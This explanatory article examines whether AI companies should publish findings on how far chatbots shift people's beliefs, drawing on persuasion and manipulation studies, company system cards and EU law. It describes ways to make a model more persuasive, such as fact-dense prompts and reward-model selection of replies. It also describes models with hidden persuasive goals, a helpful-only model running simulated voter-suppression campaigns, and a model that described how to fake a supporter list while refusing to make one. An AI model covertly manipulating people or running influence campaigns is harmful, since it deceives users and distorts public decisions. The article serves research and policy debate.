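# Should AI Companies Publish Findings on How Easily AI Changes People's Beliefs?

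## What AI persuasion studies measure and what there is to publish

An AI company, meaning a firm that develops leading AI models, can measure how far its chatbot moves people's opinions by paying a few thousand people to discuss a topic such as tax or immigration with it, and asking for their views before and after. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this with its model Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The company can then publish everything, including the instructions that made the chatbot most convincing. It can also publish one headline figure, give the details to a regulator, or keep all the results to itself. The choice is difficult because a result that helps election officials prepare for AI persuasion may also show a propagandist which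 approach to copy.

### Persuasion, manipulation and dual use

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion broadly, as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In rational persuasion, the benign kind, the persuader is open about the goal and offers evidence that the listener can examine and reject.

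Researchers use the word "persuasion" differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses it only for giving reasons and treats manipulation as separate. A broader sense that covers both fits the experiments better, because an opinion score shows that someone's opinion changed but not how. For that reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy", although they set out to study manipulation.

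In practice the line is hard to draw, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, acknowledges. A chatbot might give a person twenty true facts that can be checked, all on one side of a question, while hiding that it has orders to win that person over. Most of the experiments that matter for the publication debate combine real evidence and concealment to some degree.

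Persuasive ability is also dual-use, meaning it can serve good or harmful purposes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Belief in the theory fell substantially when the researchers told the models to argue against it and rose substantially when they told the models to argue for it. The experiments showed no consistent advantage for the truth. However, instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. Publishing such a paper might therefore encourage attackers, but it also gives companies a remedy they can apply quickly.

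### How an experiment arrives at a number

In the basic design, researchers measure people's opinions before and after a conversation, and compare them with a control group that goes through the same steps without the persuasion. In an invented example, two thousand people rate their support for a congestion charge from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). A computer randomly assigns half of them to a chatbot that argues for the charge and the other half to a chatbot that talks about pets. The first group's average rises from 40 to 52. The second group's rises from 40 to 42, perhaps because answering the same question twice makes people think again. The first group would probably have risen 2 points without the persuasion too, so the persuasive effect is 10 of its 12 points. Because random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, researchers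 can also subtract one final average from the other (52 − 42 = 10).

The ten-point shift is an average, so it would be the same whether everyone moved ten points or one person in five moved fifty and the rest did not move. It does not mean that ten percent of people changed sides.

The number also depends on what the control group did. In the congestion-charge example, the controls heard nothing about the subject, so the 10 points are the effect of the whole conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave their controls information cards chosen to favour one side, as the chatbot did. Their figures therefore show what a chatbot adds to slanted reading, which is a harder test, and should not be compared with figures from a study whose controls chatted about pets. (They also measured more than opinions, asking participants to commit to an action and to put money behind it.) A company's claim that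 its model moves opinion by five points tells readers little unless the company also describes the control group.

The same persuasion result can seem much larger when reported as a percentage increase than as a change in points. If a technique raises a chatbot's average effect from 4 points to 6 on a 100-point scale, the chatbot has become 50% more persuasive and moves the average listener 2 points further.

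### The 2025 study of 707 political issues

In December 2025, *Science* published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and from universities including Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. No AI company ran the study, but a company could run one just like it, and the paper describes it in enough detail to show what information the company would have afterwards.

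Between December 2024 and May 2025 the team ran three experiments with British adults from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. The experiments involved 42,357 different people, many of whom took part more than once, so the headline total of 76,977 participants includes repeats. Before a conversation, each person answered three questions about a political position on a scale from 0 to 100 and wrote down their reasons. The 707 positions were balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning. The person then chatted with one of 19 models for two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The model was instructed to persuade the person without revealing that aim, which participants learned only in the debriefing. In the second and third experiments, the control group chatted with an AI about dogs, office work and other harmless subjects.

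An average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by about 6 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them nearly 3 points more. The researchers then varied a series of factors to see which increased the effect.

The largest proportional gain came from post-training, the further training of a finished language model to shape its behaviour, here to make it more persuasive. The team tried two kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other kind used a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the person reading it. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least twelve candidate replies, and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

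On the open-source models, imitation (supervised fine-tuning) increased the persuasive effect by 0.26 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, while the reward model increased it by 2.32. The reward model helped most with Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop and whose effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points. The study's headline figure of "up to 51%" comes from this best case. On commercial models, which their developers had already post-trained heavily, the average gain was 0.63 points. Oxford's press release, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025), attributes the figure to both supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling, which overstates the contribution of fine-tuning. In the release, Hackenburg also says that very small models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.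 This holds for OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same experiment, but not for its GPT-4.5, which scored 11.44.

Prompting, which costs almost nothing, came next. The team wrote eight sets of instructions, most of them based on research into how people persuade each other. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, while models told to lead with facts, evidence and new information moved it by 10.60, or 27% more. Deep canvassing, where the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, and moral reframing, which ties the position to the listener's own values, both did worse than the basic instruction, despite their good reputation among human campaigners. The researchers note that these techniques may simply suit a machine badly.

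Personalisation added little to the models' persuasiveness. Public worry about political persuasion has centred on microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to individuals, at least since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have done it in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's age, politics, initial opinion and stated reasons, which increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average. No method of personalisation added more than one point. Model size mattered somewhat more. On the fitted curve, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model corresponds to 1.59 extra points. However, two versions of GPT-4o that were presumably the same size, but which OpenAI had post-trained differently, differed by 3.5 points.

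The researchers concluded that the successful techniques share a high information density, which they measured as the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o made over 25 such claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between all the study's conditions. This is good evidence that information density increases persuasion, but not proof, because the team randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims. Other features of a fact-heavy style, such as an air of authority, may explain part of the effect. The correlation between density and persuasion across instructions was 0.77, with a wide uncertainty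 range of 0.09 to 0.99. Later work has strengthened the case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, also finds that the number of claims explains much of the AI's advantage.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The fact-checking system rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 78% as accurate under the other instructions and 62% under the information instruction. The false claims look more like a by-product than the reason the models persuaded people. When the team told one large model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, the institute's summary for general readers, suggests a plausible cause: a model told to produce more and more facts runs out of reliable ones.

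The researchers also estimated the effect of combining every method of making AI more persuasive. They used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, and found an average effect of 15.9 points in those conversations, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

When the team asked participants again one month after the first experiment, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, which is a lot for a nine-minute conversation. The effect had dropped from 8.80 points to 3.17 in one set of conversations and from 8.99 to 3.75 in another. However, the participants had agreed to take part for money, and the team doubts that many people would sit through such a conversation unprompted. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a later field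 experiment, supports that doubt.

### Four layers of a finding

Two people can disagree about whether a study like this should be published without contradicting each other, because one is thinking of the 51% figure and the other of the training recipe. It helps to consider each part of the finding separately.

| Layer | What it covers | In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How large the effect is | 9.4 points for an average conversation, 15.9 with every lever combined |
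| Mechanism | Why the effect occurs | People move when the model supplies many checkable claims |
| Method | How to produce it | Tell the model to lead with facts; let a reward model choose among draft replies |
| Materials | The prompts, data and models used | The wording of the eight instructions, the training data, the analysis code, the conversation logs |

Hackenburg and colleagues published the first three layers in full and most of the fourth. Anyone can read the exact instructions and a step-by-step account of the training, and can download the analysis code and aggregated data. The team withheld the raw conversation logs to protect participants' privacy, not out of concern about misuse. The reward model was trained on those logs, so anyone copying the method would still have to collect tens of thousands of conversations, with an opinion score before and after each one, or find a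 substitute. Even this very open publication was therefore a partial release, meaning one that publishes some layers of a finding and withholds others or gives them only to vetted people.

Findings about the size of an effect, its mechanism and the method that produced it cannot always be separated. A reader who learns that facts persuade can infer half of the method, which is to tell the chatbot to use more facts. Knowing that a reward model exists, however, does not give the reader one. The size of the effect also depends on the method. In the same study, the effect was 5.93 points for a small model used as released and 15.9 for the best combination of everything tested, so a company that publishes a low figure without saying how hard it tried to make its model persuasive has not shown that the model is harmless.

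### Audiences and positions

Publishing a finding makes it available to everyone, including journalists, voters, rival states and propagandists. A company can instead share it with a narrower audience. Vetted researchers, working under an agreement, could check the result or build defences against the technique. Regulators could use it to decide whether a model needs safeguards. Other companies could learn about a problem that their own models may also have. If the company tells nobody outside, the finding can still change how it trains its next model, but outsiders can't see whether it did. A company can also share different parts of a finding with different audiences, for example by publishing the size of an effect but giving the prompts only to researchers who have signed an agreement.

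There are four main positions on what companies should do.

- **Open publication.** Companies should release their findings to everyone, methods and materials included.
- **Withholding.** Companies should keep the findings to themselves or to a small trusted circle, because some true information is dangerous to spread (an "information hazard").
- **Partial release.** The public should learn how large the effects are and perhaps why they occur, while the methods and materials go only to vetted people.
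- **A legal duty.** The law should require companies to disclose what they find, to a regulator or to the public, so that the choice is no longer theirs.

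## What AI companies have published and held back

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published work on AI persuasion, and none has kept to one of these four positions. Anthropic released an entire study in 2024, including the data, but in 2026 it published little more than the scores from a very different kind of test. Google DeepMind first published summary results, then released the materials behind them months later. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a serious risk after sixteen months.

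### Anthropic's open study of 2024

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its researchers picked 28 subjects on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side, 56 in all. Three people wrote about 250 words in favour of each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author, and five of Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated it again. The study involved 3,832 people.

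Newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class. The most persuasive, Claude 3 Opus, scored slightly below the human writers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This does not show that the two are equally persuasive, particularly as only three people judged each argument. The human writers were also ordinary participants rather than professional persuaders. Most readers kept their original rating or raised it by one point.

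In the control condition, participants read an argument against an indisputable fact, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their views. This suggests that people were not answering at random, but it does not show how far their views of an unfamiliar policy would have shifted without any persuasion. The comparisons between models still hold, but the absolute size of the effect is less certain.

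Each model wrote under four instructions: make a compelling case, write as an expert in rhetoric, argue logically, or argue with freedom to make up facts and sources. The last persuaded people most overall. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such advantage for invented facts, though they tested conversations rather than single essays. In both studies, material resembling evidence worked better than rhetorical technique.

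Anthropic released all four layers: the size of the effect, a partial explanation of it, a description of the instructions, and a public dataset with every claim, argument and score. The dataset is the most useful part for anyone who wants to build on the work, because it pairs each text with a measure of how well it persuaded people. The post's ethics section discusses the misuse of persuasive models but not of the dataset. The researchers did limit which experiments they would run, ruling out tests of AI disinformation campaigns on the real public as too dangerous. They said they were already extending the work to conversations.

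### OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risks

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework for handling the most serious risks of new models. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion among the risks the company tracked. For a series of releases from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, OpenAI reported its findings under the framework in system cards, which describe a company's tests of a new model.

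The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion from the capabilities the company tracks. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet these criteria but did not specify which it fails.

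OpenAI's decision follows fairly naturally from its definition of severe harm, which leaves out most harm to political life. A chatbot that swung a close national election might kill nobody, and economists would struggle to put a price on the damage. Someone who objects to the decision should probably object to the definition. The other criteria are more open to argument. Propaganda existed long before 2021, but the framework also counts an old harm as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost, and a chatbot can hold a million conversations at once. Opinions shift slowly and can shift back, but the result of an election usually stands.

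OpenAI's other reason is that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company points to its work on content provenance, technical labels that show where a picture or text came from, and to its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California. These labels can expose a faked photograph, but they do much less about conversations in which people know they are talking to a chatbot, which is what most of the persuasion experiments study.

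OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the persuasion category: written rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including covert influence operations. It also says OpenAI will continue to study how persuasive its models are. These measures may well prevent more harm than a test score would, but they govern how people use a model and do not commit OpenAI to disclosing how persuasive its next one is.

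The change matters for publication because OpenAI promises in the same document to publish its capability tests for every tracked category in major releases, with redactions where safety or intellectual property requires them. Nuclear risks, which also lost their tracked status in 2025, moved to a second list of research categories, for which the company promises to share summaries where feasible. Persuasion is on neither list, so under these rules OpenAI can choose whether to include persuasion results in a system card.

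None of this shows that OpenAI had found something alarming and wanted to hide it. A company might stop reporting a test because the test was poor, the results were dull, or its staff had more urgent work. But an outsider can no longer tell these cases apart. A missing result is a sign that something has gone wrong if the company has promised to report one every time, but once reporting is optional, it could mean a reassuring finding, a worrying one or no test at all.

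### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Google DeepMind has similar products and uses similar language about severe harm, but it made the opposite decision: it chose to track manipulation as a risk and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the threshold as exploratory. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

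The company published its results in two stages. In November 2025 it released the first figures with Gemini 3 Pro, in the model card (another name for a system card) and a safety report. Akbulut and colleagues published the full paper in March 2026, adding results for each subject and country, as well as a count of the manipulative tactics the model used.

The paper covers nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects and three countries. In the public policy experiments, people discussed questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer drawbacks. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them or make things up. Others talked to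 a model told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The control group read one-sided information cards.

Readers can use the counts in the paper's appendix to work out how many people switched sides. Among people who began opposed to the side that the model or the cards favoured, the table gives the percentage who ended up on that side.

| Subject | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
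|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model had its largest effect in finance and its smallest in health. In health, the model with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference (50% against 58%). This is partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, persuaded people much better than the policy or finance cards did. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and unhelpful, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in caution about medical subjects made it dull. A company that had tested its model only on supplements would have found much less cause for concern than one that had tested it on investments.

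Changes in behaviour were smaller than changes in opinion. About 40% of people who discussed a policy with the model were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. The model had no clear effect on whether people donated money. In finance, 60 to 62% staked part of a real bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% in the control group. In health, neither behavioural measure changed detectably.

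Results also varied by country, and India differed from the United Kingdom and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy, even though fewer of them became more convinced. Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that companies should test a model in the places where people will use it. These comparisons pool people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they show that Indian participants responded differently to the experiment, but not necessarily that the AI's effect was larger or smaller there.

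In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the researchers asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Surprisingly, the two versions changed opinions about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while attacks on an opposing group and attempts to sow doubt about other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when the other person was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain because another AI identified the tactics, and although it was accurate on clear cases, it matched human judgements only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

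Telling a model to manipulate people does make a difference. In health, that instruction raised the share of people who switched sides from 41% to 55%, and in finance it made people more likely to strengthen their original choice. But the study shows that a company cannot measure how much a model influences people by counting manipulative phrases in its replies. It has to run experiments on people, which is slow and expensive, and this makes the results more valuable to everyone else.

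By March 2026 Google DeepMind had released the size of the effects, some evidence on how they work, its testing method and, in King's words, "all materials necessary to run human participant studies". The paper includes the policy arguments, fund descriptions, supplement reviews, survey questions and definitions of eight manipulative tactics. It states only an aim to publish the experimental data. The company shared this much so that other developers and researchers could run the same tests. The paper's discussion and conclusion do not consider that a manipulator might use the materials too.

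That risk is probably modest, because most of these materials help someone measure persuasion rather than produce it. Anthropic's 2024 dataset is more useful for producing it, since it contains persuasive texts with a score for each. The measurement materials could still help a propagandist choose between chatbots.

### Influence campaigns in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic's recent system cards contain a different kind of evidence from its 2024 study. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, sets out two tiers of risk for harmful manipulation. The tiers come from a document that Anthropic wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the practical steps of an influence campaign that would normally need several skilled groups. It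 reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can win people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

To test for this, Anthropic placed the model in a simulation of several social media platforms and told it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. In one scenario, the model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it had to inflame divisions between groups within a country. The model could create accounts, post and track its results, but the simulation banned some accounts and limited how often the model could post. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, which has less of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, to see what the model could do without refusing.

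At the highest difficulty, Mythos 5.1 had a median score of 29.5 out of 32 for the voting campaign and 28.5 for the divisive one. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had scored 23.5 and 26. The new scores fall within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classified the result as "inconclusive" for two reasons. The model scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between levels of ability. Claude also simulated the people the model was trying to influence, so nobody knows whether either campaign would have worked on real people. The trained version, which customers use, refused both tasks.

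Both reasons are fair, and the second points to a gap in the card, which reports how competently the model ran a campaign but not how many points it moved anyone's opinion. Anthropic's 2024 study tried to measure that shift. Readers also can't check the classification, because the section gives the scores, the scenarios and an outline of the method, but not the scoring rubric, the instructions to the model or the score at which Tier 2 begins. In terms of the four layers, Anthropic published the size of a result and part of the method. There is a reasonable case for this restraint, since working instructions for suppressing votes are more dangerous than an essay on space ethics.

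Anthropic also published unfavorable results about its models. In a separate test of election safeguards, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in 90% of longer conversations with a persistent user. In one conversation, the user repeatedly asked for a list of invented political supporters. The model kept refusing, but while refusing it described how to create such a list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model handled longer conversations about influence operations worse than Opus 5. On the simulated campaign, its helpful-only version ranked above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1.

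Anthropic kept influence campaigns on its list in November 2026, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a walk-through of the new system card by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), lists a section on them under the same number as before. Anthropic has therefore made the subject a regular part of its reporting, in a form that lets readers compare one Claude model with the next but not with another company's models.

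### What outsiders publish anyway

Researchers outside the companies have made that comparison between them, which requires only access to the models and money to pay survey participants. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the Yale researchers Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. They ran one experiment in August 2025 and another that November, after the companies had released newer models. The chatbots argued about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents.

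Chen and colleagues measured the share of people who supported a position rather than averaging scores on a 100-point scale, so their figures are not comparable with the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found. In the first experiment, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for the lower fees by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the minimum wage video with a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points. The comparison favors the chatbots, because the videos lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

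In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people most, by 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The gap between Claude and Grok looks real, at least on the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, but the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also copied, word for word, the instruction to lead with facts and evidence that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. This time it gave no overall advantage. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11. Across the conversations, citing sources and numbers was barely correlated with how far people moved, while suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, was strongly correlated with it. The second correlation may well arise because chatbots suggest petitions to people who are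 already coming round. Still, the failure of the copied instruction weakens the claim that more facts mean more persuasion, at least for the newest models. Chen and colleagues could discover this only because Hackenburg and colleagues had published the exact wording.

In the first experiment, the models argued the assigned side in every conversation. In the second, they did so in all but one, in which Claude set out both sides instead. This is consistent with Anthropic's report that its trained models refuse to run covert influence campaigns, because arguing openly about the minimum wage is a much milder request. Readers can therefore learn little from a company's refusal figures about how its chatbot behaves when someone simply tells it to change a person's mind on a political question.

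Chen and colleagues printed their full instructions in an appendix, so a company that keeps its own persuasion prompts secret does not keep such prompts out of circulation. But outsiders generally have no access to the helpful-only versions of a company's models, and they usually get a new model on the same day as everyone else, including anyone who plans to misuse it. When Chen and colleagues published in March 2026, the models in their first experiment were at least seven months old. Before a model is released, election officials and rival companies can learn how persuasive it is only from the company that made it or from testers to whom that company has given early access.

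## The case for open publication, by choice or by law

Supporters of open publication say no one should have to rely on a company's goodwill to learn how persuasive its models are. They argue that people and lawmakers cannot guard against an influence they do not know about, and that outside scrutiny corrects wrong or inflated results. Without publication, they add, only the company that profits from a model knows how persuasive it is. They also argue that serious attackers can run their own tests, so secrecy mostly keeps the findings from everyone else.

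### Guarding against an influence

In December 2025, AISI acknowledged that there was little evidence of anyone using chatbots to persuade people maliciously at scale. It said it was studying AI persuasion to "identify where genuine risks lie, rather than relying on assumptions or speculation", and to design safeguards accordingly. Without its results, a legislature worried about AI propaganda would probably have started by restricting microtargeting, which added very little persuasive effect in the experiments. A ban on personalised messages would not have covered a chatbot trained to persuade people by presenting large numbers of facts.

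David Rand, a co-author of that study, also helped lead a companion study in *Nature*. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that Rand and his colleagues consider such research essential to anticipating and mitigating misuse. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, their chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Rand called this effect "shockingly large", and if it surprised a specialist, politicians were unlikely to have expected it.

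However, knowing that chatbots are persuasive may not help people resist them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the effect of warnings on 1,500 British adults who talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot followed the most effective instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues. A third of the participants saw no notice, a third saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and the rest saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim.

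Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a notice, by 13.1 with the label, and by 6.3 with the label and the instructions. The label made no difference, probably because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Learning what the chatbot had been instructed to do cut its effect in half. This benefit might fade as people get used to such notices, and the experiment can't show which part of the notice reduced the effect.

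This result supports the case for publication, but only indirectly. People were protected by a notice about the conversation they were about to have. A journal article cannot give them that notice, and a covert propagandist won't, but published research can show lawmakers which notices are worth requiring. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, which is the kind of notice that made no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest also disclosing the persuader's intent and instructions, and they would make that disclosure binding and open to audit because a campaign could lie about its purpose. Their research, like that of Chen and colleagues, depended on instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues had published.

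### Correcting wrong results

Publication also lets readers catch mistakes in how others describe the findings. Waldron quotes Rand saying that the most persuasive model in the *Science* study moved "opposition voters" by 25 percentage points. Anyone can check in the paper that this figure is the average movement on the opinion scale, not the share of people who changed sides.

Outsiders can find more serious problems when a company releases its materials. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examined a feature on the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain other people's posts. X had published the instructions it gives Grok, so the researchers could reproduce the feature and apply it to 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims backed the post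 and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, most of the claims backed the post and 4% opposed it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then removed the instructions one at a time. The imbalance came mainly from a single line telling Grok to be truthful and "based" (internet slang for unafraid of giving offence) and to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that line, the remaining bias was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers measured the slant of the text, not whether it changed readers' minds about abortion. But they traced the bias to the line that caused it, which they could not have done from a summary of test scores.

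Supporters of publication can argue that it opens a company's findings to critics the company did not choose. A company could instead show its results to a dozen vetted reviewers, who would probably spot a poorly chosen control group or an exaggerated percentage, but it would be picking those reviewers itself. Nobody appointed Chen and colleagues, whose retest cast doubt on the instruction to lead with facts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later got a large effect with the same instruction, but they chose issues on which people had proved persuadable and tested no other instruction, so the question remains open. Anyone can now try to settle it because all three teams published.

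### What only the company knows

A company can test models months before their release, in versions that refuse nothing, and can train them to be more persuasive in ways that no outsider ever sees. It also has a financial interest in the outcome, since a chatbot that is good at changing minds may be good at selling things too. Supporters of publication think that a company in this position should not be the only judge of whether its product is too persuasive. (The history of online advertising bears on this, and a later section takes it up.)

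Keeping a finding inside the company protects nobody if the developer is the party to worry about. The usual argument for secrecy assumes that the company will keep a dangerous result safe, but some persuasion researchers see the developer as a possible source of the danger. *I understand your perspective (2026)*, a study of why language models persuade people, warns that developers could use its findings to make models more persuasive to particular groups for harmful purposes. The researchers advise against this use but published the findings anyway.

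Outside tests of released models cannot replace what the company knows. This is a sound argument for sharing that knowledge with someone outside the company, but that could be a regulator rather than the public.

### Attackers who can run their own tests

Any organised group with some money can run persuasion experiments. Two academics, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, collected all their data in six days using an online survey panel. A government that wanted to influence a foreign election could do the same without needing an ethics committee's approval.

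*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations (2026)* makes a similar argument about a related problem, planting online posts so that AI search engines will cite them. The researchers give three reasons for publishing. Businesses already sell services that support this kind of manipulation. The measurements should help defenders set priorities more than they help manipulators, who can buy the know-how. And without the figures, policymakers could not judge how serious the problem is.

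However, the same researchers refuse to release their templates for generating content, or any other tool that would make misuse easier. They evidently think some manipulators would benefit from ready-made tools. Serious attackers can run their own tests, which is a good reason not to fear publishing measurements. It is a weaker reason to publish materials, because those also help people who would never have run an experiment. A later section examines how much they help.

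### From a favour to a duty

The four claims are reasons for a company to publish, but a company can accept them all and still withhold an awkward result. It may also reasonably fear that it will lose customers if it publishes and its competitors don't. A legal duty to publish removes that disadvantage by applying to every company. It can also require companies to test and report in the same way, so that readers can compare their models.

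Two American states have accepted this reasoning for other AI risks. California's legislature declared in its AI safety law, SB 53, that companies' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient" and that mandatory, standardised reporting was necessary. It added that access to information about AI capabilities would benefit public trust, since companies research the effects of their own technology internally (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's legislature used almost the same words about voluntary reporting in its RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

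A duty to disclose can still achieve nothing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy (2026)*, which covers training data, sets three conditions for disclosure to be effective. People must be able to act on the information, someone must verify and enforce the disclosure, and the rule must give developers a reason to behave differently. All three also apply to disclosing findings on persuasion.

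### What European law requires

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulation by AI but does not require anyone to publish anything. Akbulut and colleagues point out that it forbids subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high, with several conditions that must all be met, although the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an official explanation of the ban, adds that it can cover techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist. Shifting someone's view on a tax question by a few points would be unlikely to fall under the ban.

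The rules on testing and reporting come from other articles, which cover general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots. Every provider must document how it trained and tested its models, including the test results. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether this requires providers to test for, or disclose, a tendency to nudge opinions. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that an unintended slant, like Grok's, would count as one.

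Deliberate manipulation is a clearer case under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The definition mentions persuasion as well as deception, so it might cover a campaign built on carefully selected true facts.

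Signatories must test for each of these risks using state-of-the-art methods. They must also try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would, because otherwise a low persuasion score would be weak evidence that the model is safe. Qualified outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the company looks for qualified evaluators and finds none, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

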